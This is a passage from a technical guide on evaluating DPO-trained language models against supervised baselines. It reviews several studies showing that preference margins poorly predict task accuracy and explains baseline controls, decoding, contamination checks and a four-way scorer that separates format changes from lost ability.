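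Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a bare label is the format least like the long analyses that most pairs rewarded. Overlap with the preference data may also have helped extraction, since at least 81 of the 160 extraction questions concern a company and section that appear there. The supervised examples didn't include the extraction format, so the baseline's skill at it must come largely from earlier training and may be harder to lose. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

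### The path during training

Yuan saved checkpoints at steps 20 and 180, and when the smoothed margin first passed 1, 3 and 5. The figures below are averages over the eight runs, and the two kinds of routing error are given as shares of all routing questions.

| Steps | Margin | Extraction | JSON tool calls | Routing | Invalid routing label | Wrong routing label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT baseline) | 0 | 97.5% | 98.8% | 93.8% | – | – |
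| 20 | 0.75 | 98.8% | 91.9% | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 24–30 | 1.09 | 99.5% | 93.9% | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 84–98 | 3.12 | 98.8% | 89.1% | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 112–138 | 5.13 | 97.9% | 93.0% | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 180 | 6.73 | 97.0% | 95.2% | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

Routing had already lost 8.6 points at a margin of 0.75, so performance can drop even when the margin is small. Performance fell most steeply between margins of 1 and 3. The margin then more than doubled, but routing recovered by 4.9 points and tool calling by 6.2. Yuan used a constant learning rate with no warm-up, so some of the early loss may come from the optimiser rather than from preference learning itself.

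Routing partly recovered, but the model kept getting worse at choosing among the five valid labels. Near a margin of 3, it often invented labels such as `TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2`, which have the right style but aren't among the options. It did this less often later, and by the end, choosing the wrong valid label accounted for 71% of its routing errors. A developer who checked only whether the output was a valid label would have seen an improvement after a margin of 3.

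One preference metric, the average chosen reward, did dip at the same time as routing. Near margin 3, it fell to −0.07 nats per token, or about 18 nats over a 250-token answer. But this is a single coincidence in timing, and the chosen reward later returned to its starting level while routing did not.

The final margin was also a poor predictor of routing accuracy across the eight runs. The run with the largest margin, 8.0, scored 58.1% on routing, below the average. The best run scored 76.9% with a margin of 7.7, and the worst scored 48.8% with a margin of 6.3. The correlation between final margin and routing accuracy is about +0.4, which is compatible with no relationship given only eight runs.

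### The same adapters at two precisions

The margins Yuan measured on the compressed 4-bit model were larger than those on uncompressed 16-bit weights, but no single factor converts between them. For the long analyses, the 4-bit margin was 3.3 times as large on training pairs and 3.4 times as large on held-out pairs. For tool calls, it was 1.2 times as large.

| Type of training pair | Final margin, 4-bit model | Final margin, 16-bit model |
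|---|---|---|
| Long analyses | 8.12 | 2.47 |
| Tool calls | 4.92 | 4.02 |

The model seems to have learned the difference between complete and degraded analyses most strongly at 4 bits, whereas at 16 bits that seems true of the difference between right and wrong tools. Before the main runs, Yuan predicted that the long analyses would have the larger held-out margin at every checkpoint, but this was wrong at both precisions.

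The gap between the compressed and uncompressed models' margins grew during training. At the checkpoint near margin 3, the average margin over all training pairs was 2.96 on the compressed model and 2.24 on the uncompressed one. After that, the margin grew by 4.16 on the compressed model and by only 0.71 on the uncompressed one, so most of the later growth appears only on the compressed model. All the accuracy scores also come from the compressed model, so they don't show how the uncompressed version would route queries. A developer comparing margins should at least use the same precision throughout, preferably the one users will get.

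Yuan also used the uncompressed weights to measure how the probability of the correct test answers changed. Their log-probability fell by 0.15 nats per token for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for routing. The accuracy losses follow the same order but aren't proportional to these falls. Routing's log-probability fell 1.4 times as much as tool calling's, but its accuracy fell by more than eight times as many points. With deterministic generation, accuracy changes only when another answer becomes more probable than the correct one, and the average log-probability across questions doesn't show how often that happens.

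### A customer-service agent

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained a larger model on a longer kind of task. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, acts as a customer-service agent in tau2-bench, a benchmark with 375 tasks in which it talks to a simulated customer and calls tools to change bookings or orders. Tang compared the model's successful and failed attempts at the same task, found the point where they diverged, and made the two actions at that point into a preference pair. This produced 161 pairs. Tang then tested 16 training configurations on the whole benchmark and published the preference metrics for three:

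| Configuration | Chosen reward | Margin | Preference accuracy | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0.20$, 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Average score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
| $\beta=0.20$, 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| $\beta=0.15$, 150 steps, higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

A developer selecting for the largest margin or the highest preference accuracy would have chosen the configuration that Tang calls catastrophic. The two configurations with $\beta=0.20$ differ only in training length, so 50 extra steps were enough to raise the margin by 39% and undo the benefit.

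The gain in the best configuration is less certain than the losses in the worst. Compared with the model before DPO, the best configuration did better on 40 airline and retail tasks and worse on 25. Tang chose it because it had the highest score of the 16. Tang gives no error bars and built the training pairs from the same tasks used for scoring. Choosing the highest score tends to overstate the gain, but it can't explain why two other configurations collapsed on tasks they had trained on.

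Tang recommends choosing checkpoints by whether the chosen reward is still positive. This rule worked in these three cases, but Yuan's runs ended with a positive chosen reward and a 30-point loss in routing. The rule can also reject good models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, win rate at first rose as the chosen reward on held-out pairs fell below zero, and declined only after the reward had fallen much further.

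### Thirteen values of β

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) compared the final margins of separate runs. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B with DPO at 13 values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1, starting every run in the sweep from the base model. The tests were 14 short probe questions on logic, arithmetic, output format, negation and resistance to false claims. Each probe's score is a difference in per-token log-probability that is positive when the model favours the right answer.

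For LLaMA-2, the margin, a training metric, correlated at −0.91 with the average logic score, so settings with higher margins tended to do worse at logic. For Mistral, the correlation was +0.27, too weak to mean much with 13 runs, but the margin did correlate negatively with scores for output format (−0.70) and negation (−0.64).

A few of the Mistral runs show the pattern. The last column is simply the reported margin divided by $\beta$.

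| $\beta$ | Margin | Logic score | Negation score | Margin divided by $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.4 | −0.40 | +4.25 | 2,800 |
| 0.008 | 7.3 | +0.16 | +3.61 | 913 |
| 0.010 | 5.3 | +0.04 | +3.66 | 530 |
| 0.020 | 5.0 | −0.02 | +3.17 | 250 |
| 0.100 | 8.3 | −0.38 | +2.02 | 83 |

Training with $\beta=0.1$ gave the largest margin but a poor logic score and the worst negation score of the sweep. However, $\beta=0.008$ gave the second-largest margin and the best logic score. Selecting by margin could therefore have led to a good or bad choice, depending on which values of $\beta$ the developer tried.

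A more basic problem is that Pollanen gives no formula for the margin. If it includes the usual factor of $\beta$, the runs can't be compared directly, and dividing by $\beta$ almost reverses their ranking. The run with the smallest reported margin would have widened the log-probability gap by 2,800 nats, and the run with the largest by 83. That would fit the role of $\beta$ in the KL penalty, although Pollanen describes a larger $\beta$ as stronger alignment pressure. If the margin does include $\beta$, the −0.91 may partly reflect how $\beta$ scales the units, and doesn't show that widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers harms logic.

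The logic score is also a limited measure of ability because it averages only three probes. At $\beta=0.01$, Mistral's average of +0.04 combined scores of +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62, so the model still favoured the wrong answer on two probes. Near that value of $\beta$, a different random seed could change the sign of the average. The probes also don't test generated answers, and Yuan's results show that a large drop in the log-probability of correct answers can lower a task score by three points or by thirty.

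Pollanen also measured Mistral's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems. It was highest at $\beta=0.02$, where the margin was 5.0, well below its maximum. The paper treats this as a case of a benchmark improving while reasoning degrades, and describes the logic scores at that setting as strongly negative. The sweep table doesn't support that interpretation, because it gives a logic score of −0.02 there, higher than at most other values of $\beta$.

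Another experiment tested whether training at a higher $\beta$ does lasting damage. Some Mistral runs trained for 200 steps at $\beta=0.01$, while others trained for 200 steps at $\beta=0.02$ and then 200 at $\beta=0.01$. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 for the first group and −0.12 for the second, which also had worse output format. Pollanen concludes that exposure to a higher $\beta$ causes losses that persist after $\beta$ is lowered. However, the second group also trained for twice as many steps, and Pollanen ran no comparison with 400 steps at $\beta=0.01$, so longer training alone might explain the difference.

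The sweep compares settings of $\beta$ with one another. It can't show a regression from an SFT baseline, because the runs started from base models that had no supervised fine-tuning.

### Overfitting without lower conversation scores

A preference metric can also suggest overfitting when the model's answers haven't got worse. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, trained Mistral-7B on conversations and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. They expected its answers to get worse but found that they didn't.

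| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of supervised training | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, plus supervised training on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| The same first epoch, plus one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Released model, with three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

The change in AlpacaEval after one epoch of DPO is within the margin of error, but the released model is clearly ahead of the supervised one. The outcome depended on the starting point: after more than one epoch of supervised training, Tunstall and colleagues found that longer DPO training made the model worse.

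The gap between training and held-out preference metrics is a test of memorisation, and it did not predict performance on other tasks for either Zephyr or Yuan's model. Zephyr's conversation scores improved even though it overfitted its preference pairs. Yuan's model had almost the same margin on training and held-out pairs, but its routing collapsed.

Zephyr is weaker evidence about tasks with known answers. GPT-4 both rated the UltraFeedback answers and judged the two conversation tests, which favours a model trained on its ratings. Tunstall and colleagues also ran four standard benchmarks to look for regressions in reasoning and truthfulness, but they compared the results with other companies' models rather than their own supervised checkpoint, so a drop in performance on one of those tasks could have gone unnoticed.

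Later experiments suggest that the best checkpoint for conversation may not be the best for factual recall. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tracked Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models through training. A reward model compared their answers to 433 prompts with GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The best conversation results came at middling log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers, rather than at the widest gap between them. With DPO and IPO, results often declined after about 1,000 steps when the gap was very wide. On two sets of factual questions, however, models that kept the chosen answers more probable scored higher, even when their conversation results were no better.

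The same experiments also tracked a warning sign that doesn't depend on the margin, the entropy of the model's ten most likely next tokens. This entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability among those tokens. Under DPO and IPO, it rose at first and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in conversation results. Logging it takes little compute, but the evidence for it comes from judged conversation, and it is unknown whether it would have revealed a loss like the one in routing.

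### Whether a growing margin causes the loss

These experiments rule out the margin as a stand-in for task performance, because a higher margin did not always mean a more capable model. Within one run, routing performance fell and then partly recovered while the margin rose throughout. Three tasks had different outcomes at the same final margin. In Tang's configurations, the model with the largest margin performed worst.

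It is much harder to show that the growing margin does the damage, because each training step also changes many other things. In Yuan's runs, the preference loss and the retention term both raised the probability of the chosen answers, and the preference loss also lowered the probability of the rejected ones. Nearly all of the margin came from the rejected answers, but the damage may have had another source. The retention term by itself trained the model on hundreds of long analyses, which could teach it to neglect short labels. Pan and colleagues saw a similar decline in instruction following after supervised training on chosen answers.

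Two control runs would help, one without the retention term and one with only that term, but Yuan ran neither. Yuan also designed an experiment that held the margin down artificially, but dropped it because the change would have altered the KL penalty and the total amount of optimisation as well. The squeezing effect is another possible mechanism. The runs are consistent with it but do not test it.

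A model can lose abilities in a similar way without a reward margin. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of everyday value disagreements, such as individual choice over group loyalty. As training went on, the models took the trained side on almost every new question and became worse at arguing or choosing the other side when a prompt asked for it. This happened under DPO, reinforcement learning and plain supervised training, which has no rejected answers to make less likely. Heavy training towards a narrow target may therefore be the more general cause of the loss, and a rising margin may be one of its effects.

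Dierking and colleagues took Llama-3.1 models that had almost stopped following requests for the opposing view and gave them a little training on recognising which answer matched which view. The models then followed over 90% of those requests on new questions, up from near zero, and largely kept their trained preference. A model whose score collapses may therefore have stopped using an ability without losing everything it needs for it. No one has tried a comparable repair on Yuan's routing task.

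How often preference training causes losses this large is also unknown. Yuan, Tang and Pollanen trained small adapters on models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, using short runs or small sets of pairs. The decline in judged answers also appeared in the 35-billion-parameter Command R model, but the largest Pythia model was less prone to over-optimisation than the smallest, so these results show no clear trend with size. A collapse is not the normal result. In the dataset audit by Djuhera and colleagues, DPO raised average benchmark scores with every dataset, although scores on some individual tasks fell.

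## Which supervised baseline to compare with

Yuan's comparison with the SFT baseline shows that preference training lowered routing accuracy, but not whether the rejected answers caused the drop. Testing that requires a second comparison model, and testing whether SFT had already reduced some of the model's abilities requires a third. The scores below are invented, with the DPO model at 65%.

| Compare the DPO model with | What the difference shows | Score | DPO model's difference |
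|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT baseline it started from | Whether preference training helped or harmed | 60% | +5 |
| The same baseline after further SFT on the chosen answers | Whether the rejected answers added anything | 66% | −1 |
| The model before SFT | Whether the two stages together gained or lost | 70% | −5 |

Here DPO improved on its starting point, but further SFT would have done slightly better, and the finished model is still worse than the one the developer began with. SFT lowered the score from 70% to 60%, and DPO recovered half of that loss. The result depends on the comparison, so a claim of improvement has to name the model it refers to. A claim that preference training caused no regression needs a comparison with the SFT baseline.

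### The checkpoint DPO started from

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at three model sizes in *Sequent-Prover*. They trained Qwen models to answer questions by writing short logic programs and running them through Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. They first ran SFT on a stronger model's successful attempts, then ran DPO from the last SFT checkpoint, with a frozen copy of that checkpoint as the reference. DPO contrasted successful attempts with failed or poorly supported ones.

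Each model made four attempts at 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, only three of which come from datasets used in training. The last two columns show the number of problems that one of the two trained models solved at least once and the other never solved.

| Model size | Accuracy before SFT | After SFT | After DPO | Solved only by DPO model | Solved only by SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
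| 4B | 85.6% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 25 | 8 |
| 9B | 94.8% | 97.2% | 97.7% | 13 | 8 |
| 27B | 99.1% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 7 | 0 |

This is a good result for preference training. Ganguly and colleagues also split the benchmarks into seven categories, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and average accuracy after DPO was at least as high as the SFT baseline's in every category at every size. Because the scores are so close to 100%, the benchmarks can show a large loss but only a small improvement.

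The counts of problems solved by only one model show gains and losses separately, while the averages show only the net change. The 4B model gained 25 problems and lost eight, for a net gain of 17. But the attempts were random samples, so two sets of attempts by one unchanged model would also differ on a few problems. The eight losses may be bad luck, and the split of 13 to 8 at 9B could easily be chance.

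### Further supervised training on the chosen answers

A DPO model has had more training than its SFT baseline and has seen more good answers. It could improve for that reason alone, even if the rejected answers were useless. The control for this is the same SFT baseline, trained further with supervised learning on the chosen answers from the same preference pairs.

The supervised control should match the DPO run in either training steps or computation. Matching steps tests whether the rejected answers carry useful information, since both runs train on each chosen answer equally often. DPO uses more computation per step, so matching computation tests whether it is the better use of the same hardware. As a rough rule, training on an answer takes three times as much computation as calculating its probability. If all answers are equally long and calculating one probability takes 1 unit, supervised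 training on a chosen answer takes 3 units. DPO takes 8, because it trains on two answers and also runs both through the reference model. With equal computation, the supervised run can therefore make about 2.7 passes over the chosen answers for every DPO pass.

Ganguly and colleagues matched computation when they compared three versions of the 4B model on 1,000 problems from five difficult benchmarks, again with four attempts each.

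| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once | Solved all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
| Further SFT | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% |

DPO made the model three points more reliable than the SFT baseline. Further SFT produced the same gain, so the gain is not evidence that training on the rejected attempts helped. DPO beat further SFT by 1.2 points in average accuracy and 1.8 points in problems solved at least once, both small differences on 1,000 problems.

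This control has produced different results in other studies. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, further SFT lowered instruction-following scores about as much as DPO did. For Zephyr, further SFT lowered conversation scores while DPO raised them, so the preference loss clearly contributed to the improvement.

The better loss may differ between pairs in the same dataset. Pang and colleagues found that DPO on UltraFeedback pairs with nearly equal ratings tended to harm a model, but SFT on only the chosen answers from such pairs improved its judged conversation quality. They therefore propose applying DPO to pairs with clear rating gaps, then SFT to the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs with gaps below 0.5.

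### A code-completion study in which DPO failed

The largest reported gap between SFT and DPO comes from Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*. They trained code models to fill in missing code in a file, given the code before and after it. In each of 100,000 pairs, the chosen answer is the code the developer wrote. The rejected answer is a plausible but wrong version, written by a stronger model, with an error such as a call to a method that doesn't exist.

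One study compared Qwen2.5-Coder models trained with SFT on the chosen answers, with DPO on the preference pairs, and with ORPO, which adds a preference term to the supervised loss and needs no reference model. Each model's score is the share of 1,950 test gaps it filled with exactly the right code.

| Model size | Before this training | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.9% | 58.7% | 59.7% | 13.3% |
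| 7B | 42.9% | 61.7% | 62.4% | 24.2% |

ORPO is the more informative comparison with SFT, because both methods train directly on the correct code and only ORPO uses the rejected versions. ORPO scores 0.7 points higher than SFT at 7B and 1.0 points higher at 3B, or about 14 and 20 test gaps. On this test, adding 100,000 carefully constructed rejected versions taught the models almost nothing beyond what they learned from the correct code.

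The DPO result is much harder to interpret, because Erfanian and colleagues don't say which checkpoint DPO started from, what its reference model was or what value of $\beta$ they used. The single table of settings in their appendix lists the original Instruct models as the starting point. If that applies to DPO, the 7B model lost 18.7 points of accuracy and never had the supervised training that normally comes before DPO. If DPO instead started from the SFT model, it lost 37.5 points. The model got worse in either case, but the loss is twice as large in the second.

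Tuning is the other problem. The only learning rate in the table is $5\times10^{-6}$, ten times the $5\times10^{-7}$ that Ganguly and colleagues used for DPO with the same batch size. The compute records list four completed DPO and ORPO runs, just enough for one run per method at each model size, so probably nobody searched for settings that suited DPO.

The study therefore shows that one DPO configuration failed badly. It doesn't show that DPO would lose to SFT by 37 points after a fair search. The ORPO result makes it unlikely that the rejected answers themselves harmed performance. Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's low score to the model writing past the end of the gap, but cutting off the surplus lines raised the 7B score by only 1.6 points.

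Their description of DPO as collapsing in every case is also too strong. On HumanEval-Infilling, a set of 409 Python gaps in three groups, the 3B DPO model outperformed the 3B SFT model in every group. Their advice to prefer SFT for tasks where the model must stop at an exact point is still reasonable for a developer who lacks the resources to search over settings, because SFT worked at both sizes with the settings they used.

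### SFT and DPO as parallel runs

In some studies that compare SFT with DPO, neither model was trained from the other. For example, Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K mathematics problems. The SFT and DPO runs both started from the Instruct model.

| Model size | Instruct model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
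| 1.5B | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% |
| 3B | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% |
| 7B | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% |

(The 3B scores are so low mainly because the models often missed the required answer format.)

At 1.5B, DPO scored 5.3 points below SFT but 17.9 points above its parent, the Instruct model, so it was not a regression. At 7B, DPO scored 7.4 points above SFT (before rounding) and 8.0 above its parent. DPO beat its parent at every size, even where SFT was the better method.

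Li concludes that the ranking of methods depends on model size. The reversal between 1.5B and 7B is large, but three other differences between the runs could contribute to it.

First, SFT used the solutions supplied with GSM8K, while DPO used pairs of answers that the models had generated themselves. A 7B model that already solves three quarters of the problems may have little to learn from short textbook solutions, and may even write better ones. Supervised training on the chosen answers from the DPO pairs would separate the effect of the method from that of the data, but Li didn't run it.

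Li also used the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, for every method, although SFT usually gets a higher rate than DPO. In Sequent-Prover, the SFT rate was six times higher. A shared rate can therefore put either method at a disadvantage, depending on its value. In the code-completion study, the listed rate suited SFT, and DPO failed. In Li's study, the rate was low for SFT, which barely changed the score at 7B. The low rate can't be the whole explanation, since SFT gained 23 points at 1.5B with the same rate, but the 7B runs trained only small adapters while the 1.5B runs updated the whole model.

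Finally, the 7B results amount to one run per method. A bug in the training software gave every run the same data order whatever its random seed, so the repeats were identical. Li found the bug and repeated the 1.5B experiments, but not the 7B ones, with three working seeds. DPO's average dropped from 51.2% to 49.1%, and SFT stayed ahead.

Li averaged scores on three general benchmarks of science questions and common sense, and both SFT and DPO stayed within 0.3 points of the Instruct model at 1.5B and 7B. This is mildly reassuring about off-target tasks, but these benchmarks compare the probabilities of supplied answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. They could miss a failure like the one in Yuan's routing task, where the model invented labels that weren't among the options.

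### When the SFT model has also had DPO

A baseline's name may not describe all of its training. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), Sencar, Beka and colleagues tested new training data based on an Islamic ethical framework. They added about 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs to an existing training pipeline for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Three experts then compared the resulting models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model wrote each answer.

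The example answers clearly helped. The experts preferred the model trained with them in 51.3% of judgments and the original pipeline's model in 14.4%. The added preference pairs made much less difference. The model trained with both kinds of new data (SFT+DPO) won 28.0% of judgments against 20.9% for SFT-Only, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). In the rest, the experts called a tie or said that both answers failed. Their agreement on individual questions was barely better than chance.

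The SFT-Only model had also gone through the pipeline's standard DPO stage, so this inconclusive experiment did not test DPO against SFT. The two models differ only in whether that stage included the 5,400 new pairs, which made up less than 3% of its 195,000 pairs. The experiment therefore tests a small addition to the preference data, which one would expect to have a small effect.

The results also show that comparing two models through a third can mislead. The direct comparison leans towards SFT+DPO, but against the original pipeline's model, SFT-Only won 51.3% of judgments and SFT+DPO won 45.8%, which would suggest that the new pairs did harm. On 12 standard benchmarks, SFT+DPO scored higher than SFT-Only on ten, the same on one and lower on one, mostly by less than a point. Like Li's, these benchmarks compare the probabilities of supplied answers, so they are no better at detecting problems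 in generated text.

### The model before SFT

A preference-trained model can match its SFT baseline and still have lost an ability, if SFT had already removed it. For example, SFT lowered the 3B code model's score on the HumanEval-Infilling gaps that need several lines from 27.1% to 11.0% (from 32 to 13 correct answers out of 118). If the model had then been trained with DPO and still scored 11%, a comparison with the SFT baseline would have shown no regression.

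Erfanian and colleagues attribute the loss to the training answers, which were mostly one line long, so the 3B model learned to keep its answers short. The 7B model's score on these gaps rose from 16.1% to 22.9% after the same training. Larger models can also lose performance during SFT, though. The 27B Sequent-Prover model lost 1.7 points on spatial reasoning during SFT, and DPO then raised it to 1.2 points above the original score. CantoneseLLM v2 lost much more during SFT, and DPO recovered only half of the loss.

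The model "before SFT" may be instruction-tuned or purely pretrained. The Qwen Instruct models had already been trained to follow instructions before these experiments, so they can be tested in the same way as the trained models. A purely pretrained model may fail a test because its answer isn't in the expected form. Putting a few worked examples in its prompt gives a better estimate of what it could do before SFT, but the trained models should then be tested with the same examples.

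### What to keep the same

The comparison should change only the training. Both models should get the same prompt, including the special markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Li gave the 0.5B models no worked examples and the 1.5B and 7B models eight, so the scores are more suitable for comparing models of the same size than for comparing the 0.5B models with the larger ones. Numerical precision should also match, because compressing only one of the two models would mix the effect of compression with that of training.

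Decoding, the procedure for choosing each token from the model's probabilities, matters more than it may seem. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and the SFT baseline gives the right one a probability of 60% while the DPO model gives it 90%.

| Decoding | SFT baseline: correct | DPO model: correct | SFT baseline: correct four times out of four | DPO model: correct four times out of four |
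|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random sampling, temperature 1 | 60% | 90% | 13% | 66% |

A lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.2, the baseline would give the right answer about 88% of the time, almost matching the DPO model's result at temperature 1. Ganguly and colleagues sampled from every model at 0.9. Some of the gain in reliability may therefore come from more concentrated probabilities, and a lower temperature might have given the SFT baseline part of that gain without more training. Both models are worth testing with the decoding settings that users will get, and again with the most likely token chosen each time.

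The limit on answer length should be the same for both models and high enough that neither often reaches it. Preference training tends to make answers longer, so a tight limit can cut off a correct answer before its conclusion. Reporting how many answers hit the limit would show whether this is a problem. Length limits can also differ between training stages. Sequent-Prover's SFT stage used sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, but its DPO stage discarded pairs in which the prompt and answer exceeded 8,192. A control that continues SFT on the chosen answers should leave out the same long examples, or its data will also differ from the DPO model's.

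Both models' answers should go through the same scoring program, with the same rules for finding the final answer, because those rules can change the size of the gap. When Li's scorer accepted answers in looser formats, DPO's lead over SFT at 7B shrank from 7.4 points to 4.7.

The learning rate is the exception, because it can differ between methods as long as the search for it is equal. Each method needs its own range of learning rates, the same number of trials and the same rule for choosing the best one, applied to questions that don't appear in the final test. An unequal search can make one method look better when it isn't. If 16 configurations are equally good but their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will on average be about 1.8 points above their true level. Tang's reported gain, also for the best of 16 configurations, was 1.7 points.

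## Scoring answers so that a change of format is not mistaken for lost ability

A comparison with the SFT baseline can reveal lost ability only on tasks the developer tests, and only if the scorer distinguishes wrong answers from right answers given in an unexpected form.

### Choosing the tasks

A task suite for a preference-trained model needs four kinds of task, although one task can belong to more than one kind.

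| Kind of task | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the preference pairs should improve | Choosing the right software tool |
| Off-target | What the product needs but the pairs don't cover | Routing a query to one of five categories |
| Strict-format | Output that another program reads | A tool call in JSON |
| Safety | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | A request for help with a crime, and a similar but innocent one |

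Yuan's suite covers the first three but not safety. Refusals are worth testing even when nobody expects them to change, because refusal rates fell sharply in the experiment Razin and colleagues designed to raise them. The harmless requests are also needed, because a model that refuses everything would score 100% on the harmful ones.

Yuan fixed the correct answer to each test question before generating the question. A program picked a target, such as a routing category or a company, section and date, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a question to fit it. If a question didn't match its target, responses would be scored against the wrong answer, so a second model independently labelled the routing questions, and Yuan replaced any that it labelled differently or found ambiguous.

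Two simple checks catch faults in the suite. The first is to confirm that every reference answer passes the scorer, as all 480 of Yuan's did. The second is to calculate the score a model would get by always giving the same answer, which was 20% for routing, 1.25% for tool calls and 0.6% for extraction. The 30-point fall in the routing score therefore removed about 41% of the model's advantage over a constant answer.

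### Keeping the test separate from training

The final test questions must be separate from both the training data and the validation set used to choose the checkpoint, $\beta$ and the learning rate.

An exact-match search is a weak test of whether the test and training data are separate. None of Yuan's 480 test prompts appeared among the preference questions or the supervised prompts. But at least 131 of the 160 tool-calling questions concern a company that also appears in the preference data, because both sets draw on the same collection of filings. Searching for shared word sequences doesn't solve the problem either, because it can miss paraphrased test questions that still inflate scores, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out.

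Overlap between the test set and the preference pairs is a particular problem when comparing against the SFT baseline, because it can help only the model trained on those pairs and could hide a regression. If both models saw the test companies in supervised training, both may benefit.

The best remedy is to split the data by source before writing any questions. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) recommends assigning whole source texts to either training or testing, then checking that no reference answer appears in both. For company filings, that would mean reserving some companies for the test. Erfanian and colleagues did something similar with code by excluding from the training data every file and repository in their main benchmark.

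When overlap is unavoidable, the hieroglyphics study advises reporting separate scores for the contaminated and clean items. That only works if enough clean items remain. At most 29 of Yuan's tool-calling questions involve a new company, so one error would change the score on those questions by at least 3.4 points.

### A four-way scorer

Yuan's scorer puts each output into one of four classes, applying the tests in this order:

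1. **Format break.** The output can't be read as the required format. For extraction, it must begin with a valid JSON object containing the required fields. For routing, it must begin with one of the five labels.
2. **Exact match.** The output can be read and every field matches the reference answer, ignoring spacing, capital letters and the way dates are written.
3. **Match after normalising surface form.** The fields don't match exactly, but they do once the scorer converts equivalent forms to a common one.
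4. **Wrong content.** The output can be read, but it doesn't match even after normalisation.

The second and third classes count as correct. Only extraction has a normalisation rule, which reduces a section name to its number and any letter after it. If the reference section is "Item 7" and the other fields are right, the scorer would classify these outputs as follows:

| Output | Class |
|---|---|
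| JSON with section "Item 7" | Exact match |
| JSON with section "7" | Match after normalising |
| JSON with section "Item 7: Management's Discussion" | Match after normalising |
| JSON with section "Item 7A" | Wrong content |
| A sentence stating the company, section and date | Format break |

The letter has to stay because Items 7 and 7A are different sections of a filing. A rule that kept only the digits would mark a wrong answer as correct.

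Without normalisation, extraction appeared to collapse during training. At the checkpoint near a margin of 3, average accuracy over the eight runs was 0.616 under strict matching and 0.988 after normalisation. The SFT baseline scored 0.975, so the model had not lost the ability. In the first run, 72 of the 160 outputs failed the strict match, and 69 of those were correct except that the model had written, for example, "1" instead of "Item 1".

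By the end of training the habit had mostly faded, but 9% of outputs still needed normalising. Strict matching would have given a score of about 88% instead of 97%, low enough to look like a regression.

There is reason to be suspicious of a scoring rule that raises a disappointing score, especially if someone wrote it after seeing that score. Yuan wrote this rule in response to a pilot run, but finalised it before the main experiment, which included six runs with new random seeds. The rule is also narrow enough for a reader to check.

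A change of format can't explain the collapse in routing performance. The scorer already ignored capitalisation and accepted extra text after a label, and most of the final errors were valid labels for the wrong category.

### Cutting code to the expected length

A code model can write the right lines and then fail to stop. To separate this from wrong content, Erfanian and colleagues scored each completion twice, once as written and once cut to the number of lines in the reference answer. The effect was large on one test from SAFIM, a multilingual benchmark in which a model fills in missing code. These are the 7B results for missing blocks of code:

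| Model | As written | Cut to the reference length |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 13.4% | 37.6% |
| SFT | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| DPO | 22.2% | 30.2% |

Supervised training raised the score by 19.5 points when completions were scored as written, but lowered it by 4.7 points when they were first cut to the right length. The original model often wrote the correct block and then kept going, while the SFT model had learned where to stop but wrote the correct block slightly less often. A programmer would still notice the improvement, because a code editor would have no right length to cut to and would show the extra code.

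On the main benchmark, by contrast, cutting barely helped the 7B DPO model, so most of its errors there were wrong content.

Truncation can also introduce errors. On one small set of Python gaps, it lowered the 3B DPO model's score from 47.2% to 39.4%, although removing surplus lines should never make a correct answer wrong. Blank opening lines might explain the drop. The exact-match test ignores differences in whitespace, but a blank line would count towards the truncation limit and push real code past it. A developer should look at any answer that passes before truncation and fails afterwards.

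### Strict and flexible answer extraction

To score a mathematics problem, a program has to find the final answer in the working. The training library XTuner offers two common methods for GSM8K. Strict extraction accepts only a number after the marker `####`, while flexible extraction takes the last number in the text.

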